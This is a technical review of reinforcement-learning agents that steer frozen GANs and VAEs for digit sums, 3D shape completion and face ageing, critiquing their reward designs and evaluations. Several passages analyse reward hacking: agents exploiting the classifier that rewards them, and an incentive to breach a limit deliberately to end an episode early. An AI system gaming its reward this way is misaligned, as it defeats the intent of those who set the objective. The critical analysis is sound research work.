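The digit experiment by Abbasian and colleagues uses the simplest composite reward, one classifier term plus one discriminator term, and is small enough to check by hand. The agent receives a picture of a handwritten digit and a whole number from 0 to 9, and must make a frozen generator produce a picture of their sum. The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers used 48,000 for training, 12,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and trained everything on a single graphics card.

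### The generator and the scoring networks

The experimenters began with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into 32 numbers, called its code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code.

They then trained a GAN on the codes instead of the images, following Sarmad and colleagues, who did this for 3D shapes. The generator turns a latent vector of five numbers into a code, and the decoder turns that code into a picture. GAN training is faster and more stable with 32 numbers than with 784 pixels.

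The discriminator learns to separate generated codes from the codes of real digits. It is trained with a hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − D) for each real code and max(0, 1 + D) for each generated one, where D is the discriminator score. The loss pushes the scores of real codes up to 1 and those of generated codes down to −1, and is zero beyond those points. Spectral normalisation, which constrains the size of the weights, keeps the score from changing sharply between similar codes.

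The last component is a digit classifier trained on MNIST. The paper gives neither its design nor its accuracy on real digits.

### One training step

With these networks frozen, each trial of the agent goes as follows:

1. The software picks a training image and a random number from 0 to 9, and the encoder turns the image into its code.
2. The agent receives the code and the number, and outputs a latent vector of five entries, each between −1 and 1.
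3. The generator turns the latent vector into a new code, and the decoder turns that into a picture.
4. The classifier gives the probability C that the picture shows the correct sum, and the discriminator gives its score D.
5. The agent receives the weighted sum of the two as its reward.

The agent never receives the label of the input digit, so it has to learn to read the digit from the digit's code. The software uses the label only to work out which sum to reward.

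Abbasian and colleagues set the classifier's weight to 30 and the discriminator's to 1, to give priority to producing the right digit. They describe the discriminator term in words, as a hinge loss that rises towards 0 from below as the image becomes more realistic, and they give 30 as the maximum reward. Both statements fit the formula

r = 30 · C + min(0, D − 1).

The agent learned with TD3. It first ran 50 random trials to fill its memory, then trained for 500,000 steps. The experimenters measured its reward on the validation images every 10,000 steps, and the reward came close to 30 in most of these checks. They then tested the agent on all 10,000 test images, each with a random number to add.

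| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct sums | 95.31% |
| Correct sums with noise added to the input images | 81.79% |
| Mean classifier term, out of 30 | 28.58 |
| Mean discriminator score, generated images | 0.70 |
| Mean discriminator score, real test images | 0.71 |

### Accuracy by the reward's own classifier

Dividing 28.58 by 30 gives a mean classifier confidence of 0.953, almost exactly the accuracy of 95.31%. The two figures match when a classifier is nearly always certain. It then gives the wanted digit a probability close to 1 in every success and close to 0 in every failure, so the mean confidence is about equal to the share of successes. Abbasian and colleagues present the 28.58 as evidence of high image quality, but it mostly repeats the accuracy figure.

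The accuracy was also measured with the classifier that supplied the reward. The agent spent 500,000 steps learning which latent vectors raise this network's output. A picture that fooled the classifier would have earned the full reward during training and counted as correct in the test, so the test cannot detect over-optimisation of the classifier.

Other image generators have had this problem. *AdaGen* (2026), which also trains an agent by reinforcement learning to control image generation, describes a version that reached a good (low) FID of 2.56 but could still produce poor-looking pictures. When the reward came from a ready-made network for judging image quality, the pictures drifted towards a single style.

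However, the agent is unlikely to be fooling the classifier on a large scale in the digit experiment. It controls only five bounded numbers, and the generator learned to turn such numbers into digits, so the agent has little room to make strange pictures that exploit the classifier. The examples in the paper also show the right digits, although Abbasian and colleagues say they are curated. The true accuracy is probably close to 95%, and could be higher if the classifier misreads some good digits.

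A better check would have taken little effort. One person labelling 200 outputs by eye would have given a result accurate to about three percentage points. The experimenters could also have trained a second classifier only for evaluation, as researchers have done in some other steering experiments. Chance variation is not a concern with 10,000 test images, since it is about 0.4 points either way. Results could vary more than that between training runs, and the paper gives no results for repeated runs.

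### How much the discriminator contributes

A mean discriminator score of 0.70 corresponds to a hinge term of about −0.30, so the realism term lowers the average reward by about 0.3 points, while the classifier contributes 28.58. The exact average hinge term may be somewhat lower, because scores above 1 earn nothing extra and so can't make up for low ones.

At these weights, a rise of 0.0033 in classifier confidence offsets a fall of 0.1 in D. If D fell from 0.7 to −1, the score the discriminator is trained to give fakes, it would lower the reward by 1.7 points. Raising the confidence from 0.94 to 1 would add 1.8, so the agent would get a higher reward with an obvious fake.

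The discriminator can still break ties between latent vectors that all give a confidence above 0.999, because their classifier terms differ by less than 0.03 points. But the agent learns about these differences only through its critic, which has to predict rewards from about 0 to 30. For the agent to use a difference of 0.1 in D, the critic's predictions must be accurate to about 0.3% of that range, and the paper doesn't show whether they are.

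Training again with the discriminator's weight set to zero would show whether the discriminator makes a difference. If the pictures came out the same, the frozen generator alone was keeping them realistic. Abbasian and colleagues report no runs with other weights, so their experiment can't show that a composite reward works better than a classifier alone, or that 30 to 1 is a good ratio.

The paper treats the nearly equal scores of 0.70 and 0.71 as a sign that the generated images are about as good as real ones. The term's small weight supports this reading, because it gave the agent little incentive to exploit the term. However, the generator had already been trained to raise this discriminator's score, so its ordinary outputs may score 0.70 as well. The paper doesn't report their average. If it is also about 0.70, the result shows that steering didn't harm realism, but not that the reward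 improved it.

A hinge-loss discriminator can also give similar scores to real and generated items because it has stopped telling them apart. Where real and generated codes are equally common, the average loss is proportional to (1 − D) + (1 + D), which equals 2 for every D between −1 and 1. The discriminator could therefore give everything a score of 0.7 without increasing its loss. Scoring deliberately spoiled digits would show whether it still responds differently to bad images.

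The paper also doesn't make clear what the discriminator takes as input. Abbasian and colleagues trained it on codes of 32 numbers, but they describe an environment in which the decoded picture goes to both the classifier and the discriminator. A network built for 32 inputs can't accept 784 pixels. Either the software first encodes the picture again, or the discriminator scores the generator's code directly, as in Sarmad and colleagues' system. In the second case, any blur or distortion the decoder adds doesn't affect the realism score.

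### Random draws as a comparison

The paper does not compare its method with any other way of choosing the latent vector. Abbasian and colleagues argue that a gradient-based search for each new image would be slower and less accurate, but they don't test either claim. Drawing the vector at random is easy to assess without an experiment.

Suppose the generator produces all ten digits equally often and the input digit is known. We draw N latent vectors from the prior, decode them, and keep the picture with the highest classifier confidence for the correct digit. The chance that none of the N pictures shows that digit is 0.9^N. For N = 29 this is 4.7%, so the best of 29 random draws shows the correct digit 95.3% of the time, which matches the trained agent's success rate. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a digit that the generator produces only half as often as assumed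 here.

| Random draws | Wanted digit is 10% of outputs | Wanted digit is 5% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 40.1% |
| 22 | 90.2% | 67.6% |
| 29 | 95.3% | 77.4% |
| 44 | 99.0% | 89.5% |

The agent has to identify the input digit, so a fair comparison with random drawing should include that step. Small image classifiers commonly classify about 99% of MNIST test digits correctly. If a classifier that accurate identifies the input digit first, random drawing needs 32 draws instead of 29 to match the agent.

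An even simpler method works because the reward depends on the input only through the sum. We could draw random latent vectors until we have one good example of each digit, which takes about 29 draws on average, and store those ten vectors. For each new input, the classifier identifies the digit, the software adds the number, and the generator decodes the stored vector for the sum. This needs one pass through the classifier and one through the generator. It fails only when the classifier misclassifies the input, so it would probably beat 95.31%.

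The ten stored vectors would fail if the output had to keep some of the input's handwriting style, such as its slant or stroke thickness. Abbasian and colleagues call their task image-to-image translation, which normally implies this kind of resemblance. Their reward doesn't require it, so a slanted 5 with the instruction "+2" may become any 7.

### What the agent learned

The experiment does show that an agent can learn a one-pass map from an input and an instruction to a latent vector. Picking a digit at random would succeed 10% of the time, so somewhat lenient scoring can't account for a success rate of 95.31%. The agent had no examples of correct latent vectors and received only one number per trial, yet it learned to recognise the digit in a code, combine it with the instruction and find a suitable part of the latent space. The test images were new, so its ability to recognise digits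 also carries over to unfamiliar handwriting.

Answering in one pass saves little time here, since generating 29 small digits is already fast. With a large image generator, 29 attempts per request would take a lot of computation. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* seeks the same saving in current image models. Its network corrects the starting noise once, and after training it needs no further reward evaluations.

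It is harder to say whether the agent learned to add. There are only 100 combinations of a digit and a number from 0 to 9, and each would come up about 5,000 times in 500,000 trials, so a network could memorise them all. The experimenters could have tested this by leaving a few combinations, such as 3 + 4, out of training and checking whether the agent still produced a 7.

The sum is above nine for 45 of the 100 digit pairs, and the paper doesn't explain what the agent should produce for them. If they had all counted as failures, the accuracy couldn't have exceeded about 55%, so some rule must have covered them. The natural rule is to keep only the last digit, so that the target for 7 + 5 is 2. Abbasian and colleagues may instead have excluded these pairs. The best-of-29 calculation holds either way, because each draw is equally likely to produce any digit, regardless of how often that digit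 is the target.

The failures may come mostly from misread inputs. Mean confidence is so close to accuracy that the wanted digit must usually get a low probability when the agent fails. That suggests pictures of the wrong digit rather than poor pictures of the right one. For instance, if the agent mistakes a 4 for a 9 and adds 2, it will aim for the wrong result. A breakdown of the errors by input digit would show whether misreading is the main cause, but the paper has none.

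The test with noisy images also mainly measures how well the agent reads its input. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the input images lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. The experimenters attribute the drop to digits that even people would find hard to read. This is doubtful if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the autoencoder's loss requires. The difference between ink and background is then more than three times the standard deviation of the noise, and a digit covers many pixels, so most noisy digits should remain readable. A more likely cause is that the encoder had never seen noisy images in training and gave them unfamiliar codes. Running the classifier on the same noisy images would show how much of the drop comes from illegible digits.

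### Two latent dimensions or five

Abbasian and colleagues began with latent vectors of two numbers. They found that the outputs of the reinforcement-learning runs lacked variety, so they switched to five numbers, and the average reward rose as well. They give no figures for the variety of either version or for the average reward with two numbers.

Their explanation is that more dimensions let the generator capture more features of the digits, which is plausible. With two numbers, all ten digits share a flat square, which leaves little room for differences in slant, width and stroke. However, adding dimensions did not make the agent use the extra variety. Two different pictures of a 5 may lead to two different 7s, but the reward has no term for variety, so an agent that always produced the same 7 would lose no reward.

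An agent that produced only ten pictures, one for each digit, could have achieved every figure in the results table. A simple check would be to compare how much the outputs for a target digit vary with how much the generator's ordinary images of that digit vary. The paper reports no such measure.

The limits on the agent's choices also affect variety. The paper doesn't name the prior. If it is a standard normal, only about 15% of its draws have all five entries between −1 and 1, so the agent can't reach most of the latent vectors the generator was trained on. The vectors it can reach are all quite ordinary, so it can't stray far from the prior. If the prior is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the agent can reach all of it.

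### Later work

The seven-page paper dates from July 2023, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists a three-page version in the 2024 proceedings of the ACM Symposium on Applied Computing. Abbasian and colleagues knew of only one earlier use of reinforcement learning to control a GAN, the shape-completion system of Sarmad and colleagues, but *Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space* (2020) had already described an agent trained to change the apparent age of faces by moving through the latent space of a pretrained GAN.

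Nobody appears to have published a replication of the digit experiment. *A High-Performance RL-GAN Model for Multi-tasking Image Generation* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up. The researchers cite the experiment and combine a reinforcement-learning agent with a GAN to restore images, but they replaced the learning algorithm, the actor-critic loss and the network structure. They report faster training, faster processing and better output than the usual approach of stacking several GANs. Because the task and so many components changed, these results neither confirm nor contradict the figures for digits.

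A less closely related paper, *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Miao, Poupart and colleagues, 2025), applies the same one-step set-up to a modern image generator. It trains an agent that reads a text prompt and chooses the starting noise for a frozen, four-step version of Stable Diffusion. The agent is not a small network, with about 187 million parameters. It outputs a normal distribution over starting noise instead of a single vector, and a KL penalty keeps that distribution close to the prior. The reward uses no discriminator and is a weighted sum of three learned scores, two for how much people would like the image as an answer to the prompt and one for its general visual appeal.

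Miao and colleagues evaluate their agent with the same three scores that made up its reward, so their evaluation has the same problem as the digit experiment's. Unlike Abbasian and colleagues, they report how the frozen generator scores with ordinary random noise. On a benchmark of 1,632 prompts, the sum of the three scores rose from 55.29 without steering to 55.58 with it, a gain of about 0.5%. The advantage shrank further when the generator used more denoising steps.

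## Experiments that change the reward terms: shape completion and face ageing

The digit experiment used one reward with fixed weights, so it can't show what each term contributes. Two older studies provide more evidence. In RL-GAN-Net, a shape-completion system, the reward is a weighted sum of three terms, and Sarmad and colleagues retrained the agent with some of them removed. A face-ageing system from 2020 uses thresholds instead of a sum. Both systems use generators that newer models have since superseded.

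### Completing a 3D scan

A 3D scanner records an object as a point cloud, a list of positions on its surface, with holes wherever the scanner had no clear view. Sarmad and colleagues used 2,048 points to represent each of 26,829 cars, aeroplanes, chairs and desks from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. To imitate incomplete scans, they picked a random point on each shape and deleted all the points within a certain radius, which removed between 20% and 70% of the total.

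The pipeline, which the digit experiment later copied, uses an autoencoder and a GAN trained on the autoencoder's 128-number codes. The autoencoder turns a partial scan into a distorted code. From this code, the agent has to pick a latent vector z that makes the frozen generator G produce a clean code, which the decoder then turns into a complete shape.

The agent learns from the reward

r = −100 · L_points − 10 · L_code + 0.01 · D(G(z)).

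- L_points is the Chamfer distance between the scan and the completed shape. For every point in one cloud, it takes the squared distance to the nearest point in the other. It adds these up, then does the same in the opposite direction.
- L_code is the squared distance between the generated code and the scan's own code.
- D(G(z)) is the discriminator score of the generated code.

The three kinds of term come from *High Fidelity Semantic Shape Completion for Point Clouds using Latent Optimization* (Agrawal and Gurumurthy, 2018), which ran a new gradient search over z for each scan. The code distance and the discriminator score each started with a weight of 0.001, which was multiplied by 0.9998 after every step. As the search went on, realism and overall shape therefore counted for less relative to the fit to the scanned points. The search stopped as soon as the discriminator score began to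 fall. As in CoachGAN, the search ran over z because changing the code directly could have fooled the discriminator.

An agent that answers in one pass has no early and late steps, so Sarmad and colleagues kept the weights fixed. They looked at the raw losses over several trials and chose weights that stopped any term from dominating. In their example, dividing a loss of about 1,000 by 100 makes it equal to another loss of about 10. The point distance's weight is 10,000 times the discriminator's because the raw losses differ in scale, not because geometry matters that much more than realism.

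Terms of equal size can still have very unequal influence. A loss that always lies between 1,000 and 1,001 is large but acts almost like a constant, and a constant has no effect on a one-step choice. It would be safer to set the weights by how much each loss varies across random latent vectors for the same scan.

### Removing terms from the reward

With the point distance alone, the agent failed to complete the shapes. With the code distance alone, it found the right category, but the details often didn't match. Adding the point distance to the code distance improved the alignment. With the discriminator alone, the agent produced reasonable shapes unrelated to the scan. Sarmad and colleagues conclude that the agent needs all three terms.

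The evidence is sample pictures of one shape per category, with no scores. The pictures are enough to show a large difference, such as the point distance failing on its own, but they are much weaker evidence that adding the discriminator improves a reward that already contains both distances.

The discriminator-only result is also hard to interpret. A frozen generator given a random number would produce a reasonable shape unrelated to the scan too, so the pictures would look the same even if the agent had learned nothing from the discriminator.

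A separate measurement suggests that the discriminator term had little influence. As the share of missing points rose, both distances grew, but the average discriminator loss hardly changed. Sarmad and colleagues attribute this to the trained generator staying within its learned distribution whatever z it receives. If the discriminator score also varies little across latent vectors for a single scan, it has almost no effect on the agent's choice. The averages don't establish this, but a plot of the score against z would have shown whether it is true.

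The point distance may have failed partly because the Chamfer formula measures in both directions. In a correct completion, the points that fill the hole lie far from any scanned point, and each of them adds to the loss, so a wrong shape that closely follows the scanned part can score better. Measuring only from the scan to the completed shape would remove this penalty. Sarmad and colleagues suggest a different cause, that a single number gives the agent too little information about where to put 2,048 points. But the code distance is also a single number, and it worked alone.

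### An action of one number

The agent's action was a single number, the only entry in the generator's latent vector, and the actor's last layer kept it between −1 and 1. Sarmad and colleagues used one entry to keep the agent's task small, and they report that versions with 6 and 32 entries performed no differently. Their table of the generator's layers lists 32 inputs, but they state in the text that every experiment used one.

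With a one-dimensional input, the generator can only produce shapes that lie along a curve in the 128-dimensional code space. This fits the researchers' observation that the agent often does little more than find the right category. It also leaves the agent almost no room to drift away from the prior, which helps to explain the steady discriminator loss.

Choosing one number hardly requires reinforcement learning. We could run the generator once on 1,000 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 and store the resulting codes with their discriminator scores. Comparing a new scan's code with all 1,000 stored codes takes 128,000 multiplications, while one pass through the actor takes more than 300,000. We could then use the point distance to choose among the ten closest. This would not work with 32 entries, where even ten values per entry give 10³² combinations. Without figures for the 32-entry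 version, RL-GAN-Net is weak evidence that an agent can search a large latent space.

### Speed, classification and failures

The agent takes 1.0 to 1.3 milliseconds to turn a scan's code into a clean one. The gradient search of Agrawal and Gurumurthy takes 324 seconds for a batch of 50 shapes, or about 6.5 seconds per shape. The agent's time excludes encoding and decoding, and the two teams may have used different hardware, but neither is likely to explain a difference of several thousandfold.

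To test the completed shapes, Sarmad and colleagues trained PointNet, a classifier for point clouds, on complete shapes from the four categories. The reward did not use PointNet, so this is a better test than the one in the digit experiment. The table gives PointNet's accuracy on scans with different percentages of points missing.

| What PointNet receives | 20% missing | 50% missing | 70% missing |
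|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed scan | 98.6% | 73.9% | 50.2% |
| Scan passed through the autoencoder | 98.5% | 80.4% | 69.6% |
| Shape completed by the agent | 97.7% | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Agent or autoencoder, chosen by the discriminator | 98.1% | 93.3% | 83.8% |

When 70% of the points are missing, accuracy rises from 50% to almost 84%, but the autoencoder alone accounts for more than half of that gain. When 20% are missing, the agent makes the result slightly worse. PointNet, the classifier, was trained only on complete shapes. A classifier trained on incomplete shapes might have done well without any completion, but Sarmad and colleagues don't report that comparison.

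The test measures only whether the category is right, so a system that returned the same chair for every damaged chair would score just as well. Because the frozen generator usually produces a recognisable car or chair, the agent's 82.5% is roughly the share of scans for which it picked the correct category.

The agent does less well on Chamfer distance to the true shape. With 70% of the data missing, it was about level with the autoencoder. On scans from an earlier study, many of which had only small gaps, the average distance was 0.0690 for the agent and 0.0531 for the autoencoder. The untouched scans scored 0.0688, so by this measure the agent's completions were no better than leaving the holes in. Sarmad and colleagues argue that the Chamfer distance undervalues their results, because a scan scores well for points that match exactly and visible holes affect the score little. In some of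 the failures they show, the agent chose the wrong category, and in others it chose the right category but produced a different object.

The discriminator was more clearly useful as a switch between the agent's code and the scan's own code, which improved on the agent alone at every level of damage. A damaged scan's code can look much less realistic than a generated one, so the discriminator has a larger difference to detect than between two outputs of the same generator.

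*LaS-Comp* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) completes shapes with much larger generators, steering frozen diffusion or flow models of 3D objects without training an agent. At each denoising step, it decodes the current estimate, overwrites the scanned region with the scan and encodes the result again. This means the method doesn't rely on a reward to keep the completed shape close to the scanned points. A single gradient step on the latent representation then smooths the join. The method takes about 20 seconds per shape, far longer than RL-GAN-Net, but it isn't limited to four categories. Its test datasets include one with 30 objects from 30 categories.

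### Making a face older or younger

*Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space* (2020), by Kumar Shubham and colleagues, uses a much larger latent space. Its frozen generator, Progressive GAN, turns a latent vector of 512 numbers into a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) trained this generator on 30,000 celebrity portraits in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. The agent starts from the latent vector of one face and has up to 60 steps to make the person look older or younger.

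It builds on InterFaceGAN, a simpler method that Shen, Gu and colleagues described in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019). They generated 500,000 faces, scored each for age with a trained network, and kept the 10,000 with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They used most of these to fit a flat boundary between old and young faces in latent space. The direction n perpendicular to the boundary is the age direction. If z is a face's latent vector, z + αn gives an older face as α grows.

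The straight line has two drawbacks. First, the age direction overlaps with the gender direction (their cosine is 0.49), so moving 3 units towards "older" also moves about 1.5 units towards "male". Shen and colleagues correct this by subtracting the gender component from the age direction. Second, the picture stops looking like the same person once the vector is more than about 5 units from the boundary.

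Shubham and colleagues keep the age direction and let the agent add a correction. At every step the agent outputs a second direction k, made up of 512 numbers, and two weights w₁ and w₂. The latent vector then moves to

z + 0.7 · (w₁n + w₂k),

with n reversed if the person should get younger. The path can therefore curve, and its shape can differ from face to face.

### A reward made of thresholds

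After each step, one network estimates the age of the new face. Ages fall into five-year groups, and most of the generator's faces look between 20 and 60. Another network, AlexNet, compares the new face's features with those of the starting face, and the squared distance between them measures how much identity has been lost. The reward depends on which limits the step stays within.

| Result of the step | Reward |
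|---|---|
| New age group in the wanted direction, feature distance up to 750 | +4 |
| New age group in the wanted direction, feature distance from 750 to 900 | +2 |
| Feature distance above 900, or latent vector too long or too short | −25, and the episode ends |
| Anything else | −1 |

There are two identity limits because a large change in age has to alter the face. A 55-year-old has wrinkles that the same person lacked at 20, and a single strict limit would rule out the extreme ages. The reward has no discriminator term, so Shubham and colleagues rely on the limit on latent length to keep the pictures realistic.

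The penalties are small enough that the agent can do better by breaching a limit to end the episode, a problem like others that arise when rewards affect episode length. Suppose the agent has found every age group it can reach within the identity limit, but some groups remain. The episode continues, and the agent loses 1 point per step. If more than 25 steps remain, it loses less by breaching a limit at once than by waiting for the end, ignoring any discounting of later rewards. For example, if it runs out of reachable groups after 10 steps, it would lose 50 points by waiting and 25 by breaching. A penalty larger than 60 would remove this incentive. The paper doesn't report how often the trained agent's episodes ended in a breach.

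### The limit on latent length

The limit requires ½ · |512 − ‖z‖²| ≤ 3, so the squared length must lie between 506 and 518. Shubham and colleagues derive the form of the limit from the typical set, the region that contains nearly all draws from a distribution, but with these numbers the limit excludes most draws.

For a standard normal vector with 512 entries, the squared length has a mean of 512 and a variance of 2 × 512 = 1,024, so the standard deviation is 32. The permitted band extends only 6 to each side, or 0.19 standard deviations, and contains about 15% of draws. The other 85% would count as too long or too short, although they come from the prior itself. If episodes started from raw normal draws, most began outside the band, and the agent had to correct the length on its first step to avoid the penalty. Scaling every vector to the right length beforehand would prevent this, but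 the paper doesn't mention doing so.

The band also rules out long straight moves. A step of length t at right angles to the current vector adds t² to the squared length. Starting from a squared length of exactly 512, the agent can move only √6, or about 2.4 units, before it exceeds the limit. A 5-unit move of the kind InterFaceGAN makes would add 25. To go further, the agent has to follow a curve around the sphere.

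The length of the latent vector z probably doesn't affect the picture, though all this assumes that it does. Karras and colleagues describe Progressive GAN's latent vectors as random points on a 512-dimensional hypersphere, so training used a single length. Hugging Face's *pggan generator*, a PyTorch version of the network, first divides z by the root mean square of its entries. This gives every vector a length of √512, so vectors that point the same way produce the same image whatever their original lengths. A diagram of the traditional generator in Karras (2019) also starts with a normalisation step.

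Shubham and colleagues don't state whether their copy of the generator normalises its input. If it does, as seems likely, the limit can't protect realism as they intended, and their explanation for the quality of their images is wrong. The limit would still affect learning, because it would end episodes over a property that makes no difference to the image.

Even in a generator that responds to length, this check would miss vectors with an unusual direction. A vector of length √512 that points exactly along the age direction would pass the check, although it lies 22.6 units from the boundary. Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one draw in a million lies more than 5 units out along any given direction. *Diamond in the rough* (2021), a study of how to improve GAN images, also found that image quality changes with a latent vector's direction when its length is held constant.

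The identity limit probably did more to keep the faces realistic. Each episode starts from an ordinary generated face, and a badly distorted picture would tend to have AlexNet features different enough from that face's to breach the limit of 900.

### Identity scores and human raters

Shubham and colleagues trained the agent with PPO and with A2C (advantage actor-critic), for a million steps each, and tested both versions on 300 new faces. They measured identity with VGG Face, a face-recognition network that was not part of the reward. A similarity of 1 means identical features.

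| Method | Made younger | Made older |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the average young face to the average old one, or back | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| InterFaceGAN | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Agent trained with A2C | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Agent trained with PPO | 0.94 | 0.95 |

With 300 faces and standard deviations of about 0.1 or less, PPO's lead over InterFaceGAN is unlikely to be due to chance. But the table has no measure of how much the age changed, and a method that left every face untouched would score a perfect 1. The agent had learned to stay within an identity limit that InterFaceGAN doesn't have, so its faces may have aged less. The comparison also includes SSIM and PSNR, which measure how close a picture is to a reference image. If that reference is the starting face, they also favour small changes.

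Shubham and colleagues did not compare identity similarity at equal changes of age, although they could easily have done so with the age-estimating network they already had. In *DiverAge*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) used several face-recognition systems to measure the similarity between photographs of the same real person at different ages, and found that it generally falls as the age gap grows. A very high similarity score after a supposed change of 30 years could therefore be a sign that the ageing failed.

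Four people also rated results for 300 unseen faces on a five-point scale, judging how well each method preserved identity, how well it changed the age while preserving identity, and how well it changed the age while preserving gender. Both versions of the agent scored higher than both straight-line methods on all three questions. The raters agreed moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement). Their ratings are better evidence of successful ageing than the similarity table, although they never judged the age change alone. The paper also doesn't mention whether the raters knew which method had produced which faces.

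The comparison on gender puts InterFaceGAN at a disadvantage because Shubham and colleagues used its age direction without the published gender correction, both as the baseline and inside their agent. They call this fair because both methods then start from the same direction, and they argue that nobody could train a separate correction for every unwanted change. That is a reasonable argument for an agent with a general identity limit, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agent would preserve gender better than a straight line along the corrected direction. Gender was the one attribute for which a correction already existed.

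Face ageing has also largely moved to diffusion models. Zou and colleagues generate pictures for eight age groups together and use similarities found in real photographs to guide the denoising. Their method allows several plausible older faces for the same person. The face-ageing agent's reward, like RL-GAN-Net's, has no term for variety.

### Weighted sums compared with thresholds

The two studies show different failures, but they can't establish which kind of reward works better because neither team tried both on the same task.

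A weighted sum needs terms on comparable scales. Sarmad and colleagues had to inspect the raw losses before choosing weights, and the discriminator term may still have made little difference. With thresholds, each limit keeps its own units, and no number of new age groups in a single step can make up for a feature distance of 901. But a face at a distance of 740 gets the same reward as one at 100.

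A badly placed threshold can do more damage than a poorly chosen weight. If an ordinary latent vector has a squared length of 544, one standard deviation above the mean, the agent loses 25 points and the episode ends. A small weighted penalty on the same deviation would have subtracted little and let the agent continue. Thresholds also still require a choice of weights. The values +4, −1 and −25 set the relative importance of a missed age group, a wasted step and a breach, and in a long episode they can make a deliberate breach the better choice.

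DiverAge combines features of both. Its guidance leaves a pair of generated faces unchanged if they are at least as similar as real photographs of one person at those two ages, and it corrects them more strongly the further they fall short. The guidance works during denoising and involves no agent, but a reward could take the same form. DiverAge also sets its similarity limit from data instead of by trial and error. Shubham and colleagues could have set their length limit this way by measuring draws from the prior. A band containing 95% of those draws extends about 63 to each side of 512, ten times as far as the band they used.

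## Experiments in which a separate measure checks the reward

Abbasian and colleagues tested their digit agent with the same classifier that had rewarded it. Scoring the images with a separate network can reveal those that only fool the first, because an image that exploits one network's errors often scores poorly with another.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image models with rewards, defines reward hacking in terms of the true reward, R, and the score that stands in for it, R̃. Reward hacking occurs if an agent that maximises the average of R̃ ends up with a lower average R than the original model had. In a milder failure, R rises, peaks and then falls but stays above its starting level. Experimenters can detect either failure only by measuring something close to R, and every available judge only approximates R.

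### Faces from a frozen autoencoder

Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017) steered a variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Latent Constraints*. A VAE's encoder turns an image into a small cloud of latent vectors instead of a single code. Training pushes these clouds to fill a standard normal prior, so that the decoder can generate new images from random draws. The researchers tuned their VAE for sharp reconstructions of celebrity faces, which left gaps between the clouds. Most draws from the prior landed in these gaps and decoded into bizarre faces, so staying close to the prior does not prevent unrealistic output with this generator.

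The method uses two learned critics, both of which take only the latent vector as input. The realism critic distinguishes encodings of real photographs from samples drawn from the prior. The attribute critic predicts which of ten features, such as a smile, glasses or blond hair, the decoded face will have. For gradient ascent, the researchers gave the attribute critic a weight of 1 and the realism critic a weight of 0.1, and stopped once both scores passed a threshold. To get a result in a single pass, they trained an actor that shifts a random sample to a suitable point in latent space, and a single critic that scores realism and attributes together.

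This critic was trained alongside the actor, using the actor's latest vectors as examples of fakes. If the actor finds a kind of vector that the critic wrongly accepts, further training teaches the critic to reject it. A reward built from frozen networks lacks this safeguard.

To check the results, Engel and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise the ten attributes in images. The table includes the F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. F1 is more informative than accuracy for rare attributes such as baldness, because a classifier that always answered "no" would still have high accuracy.

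| Images | Accuracy | F1 score | Weighted latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 0.936 | 0.895 | – |
| Actor without distance penalty | 0.942 | 0.906 | 80.7 |
| Actor with distance penalty | 0.928 | 0.874 | 17.0 |
| Smaller actor without penalty | 0.926 | 0.870 | 58.9 |

The classifier agreed with the intended attributes slightly more often for generated faces than for real ones. The researchers suspect that the actor exaggerates the features, giving people broader smiles or blonder hair than real photographs show. Mislabelled photographs could also explain the gap, since they count as errors on the real images. Either way, a separate classifier can miss a departure from the real data. It checks only whether a face has the wanted features, so an actor that produced only caricatures would score very highly.

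The distance penalty discourages the actor from moving far from its starting random draw. It cut the average shift by 79% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The sample pictures also became more varied, because the actor could no longer move many different draws to the same place. However, the faces made without the penalty looked a little more realistic, which makes sense for a generator whose prior has many gaps. Reducing the actor's size also shortened the shift, but by much less than the penalty did at about the same accuracy.

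A second experiment computed the score with fixed rules, so the score could not be wrong. The generator was a VAE for 16-bar melodies. One rule rewarded notes from the C major scale, and another rewarded melodies with at least 192 notes. As in ordinary actor-critic learning, the actor learned from a critic that predicted the rule's score.

| Melodies | All notes in C major | At least 192 notes |
|---|---|---|
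| Random draws | 0.43% | 0.04% |
| Actor trained on the scale rule | 70.8% | 0.01% |
| Actor trained on both rules | 62.4% | 84.9% |

At least 47% of the last actor's melodies must satisfy both rules, since the two success rates add up to 147%. If the rules were independent, only about one random draw in 580,000 would satisfy both. An agent is clearly worth training here, unlike in the digit experiment. The figures don't measure whether the melodies are good, and a dense run of notes from one scale can easily be dull.

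### An agent rewarded by a face classifier alone

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studies the privacy risk that a face-recognition system's confidence scores may reveal what the people in its training data look like. It is also one of the few papers that directly compare reinforcement-learning algorithms in the latent space of a frozen GAN. A separately trained agent searches for each person, and its reward comes only from the face-recognition classifier, with no discriminator term.

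The agent starts from a random latent vector s and chooses a vector a. The next latent vector is αs + (1 − α)a, where α is called the diversity factor. The reward has three terms:

- the logarithm of the classifier confidence for the image from the new vector, with weight 2
- the same quantity for the image from the agent's choice a, with weight 2
- the logarithm of the gap between the confidence for the wanted person and the highest confidence for anyone else, with weight 8.

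In the main experiments, α is 0 and each episode lasts one step. The new vector then equals a, so the first two terms are equal and combine into one term with weight 4. The starting vector has no effect on the reward, which makes the task a bandit problem with no meaningful state. The paper's main results come from a search for one good latent vector per person, although it presents the task as a sequential decision process.

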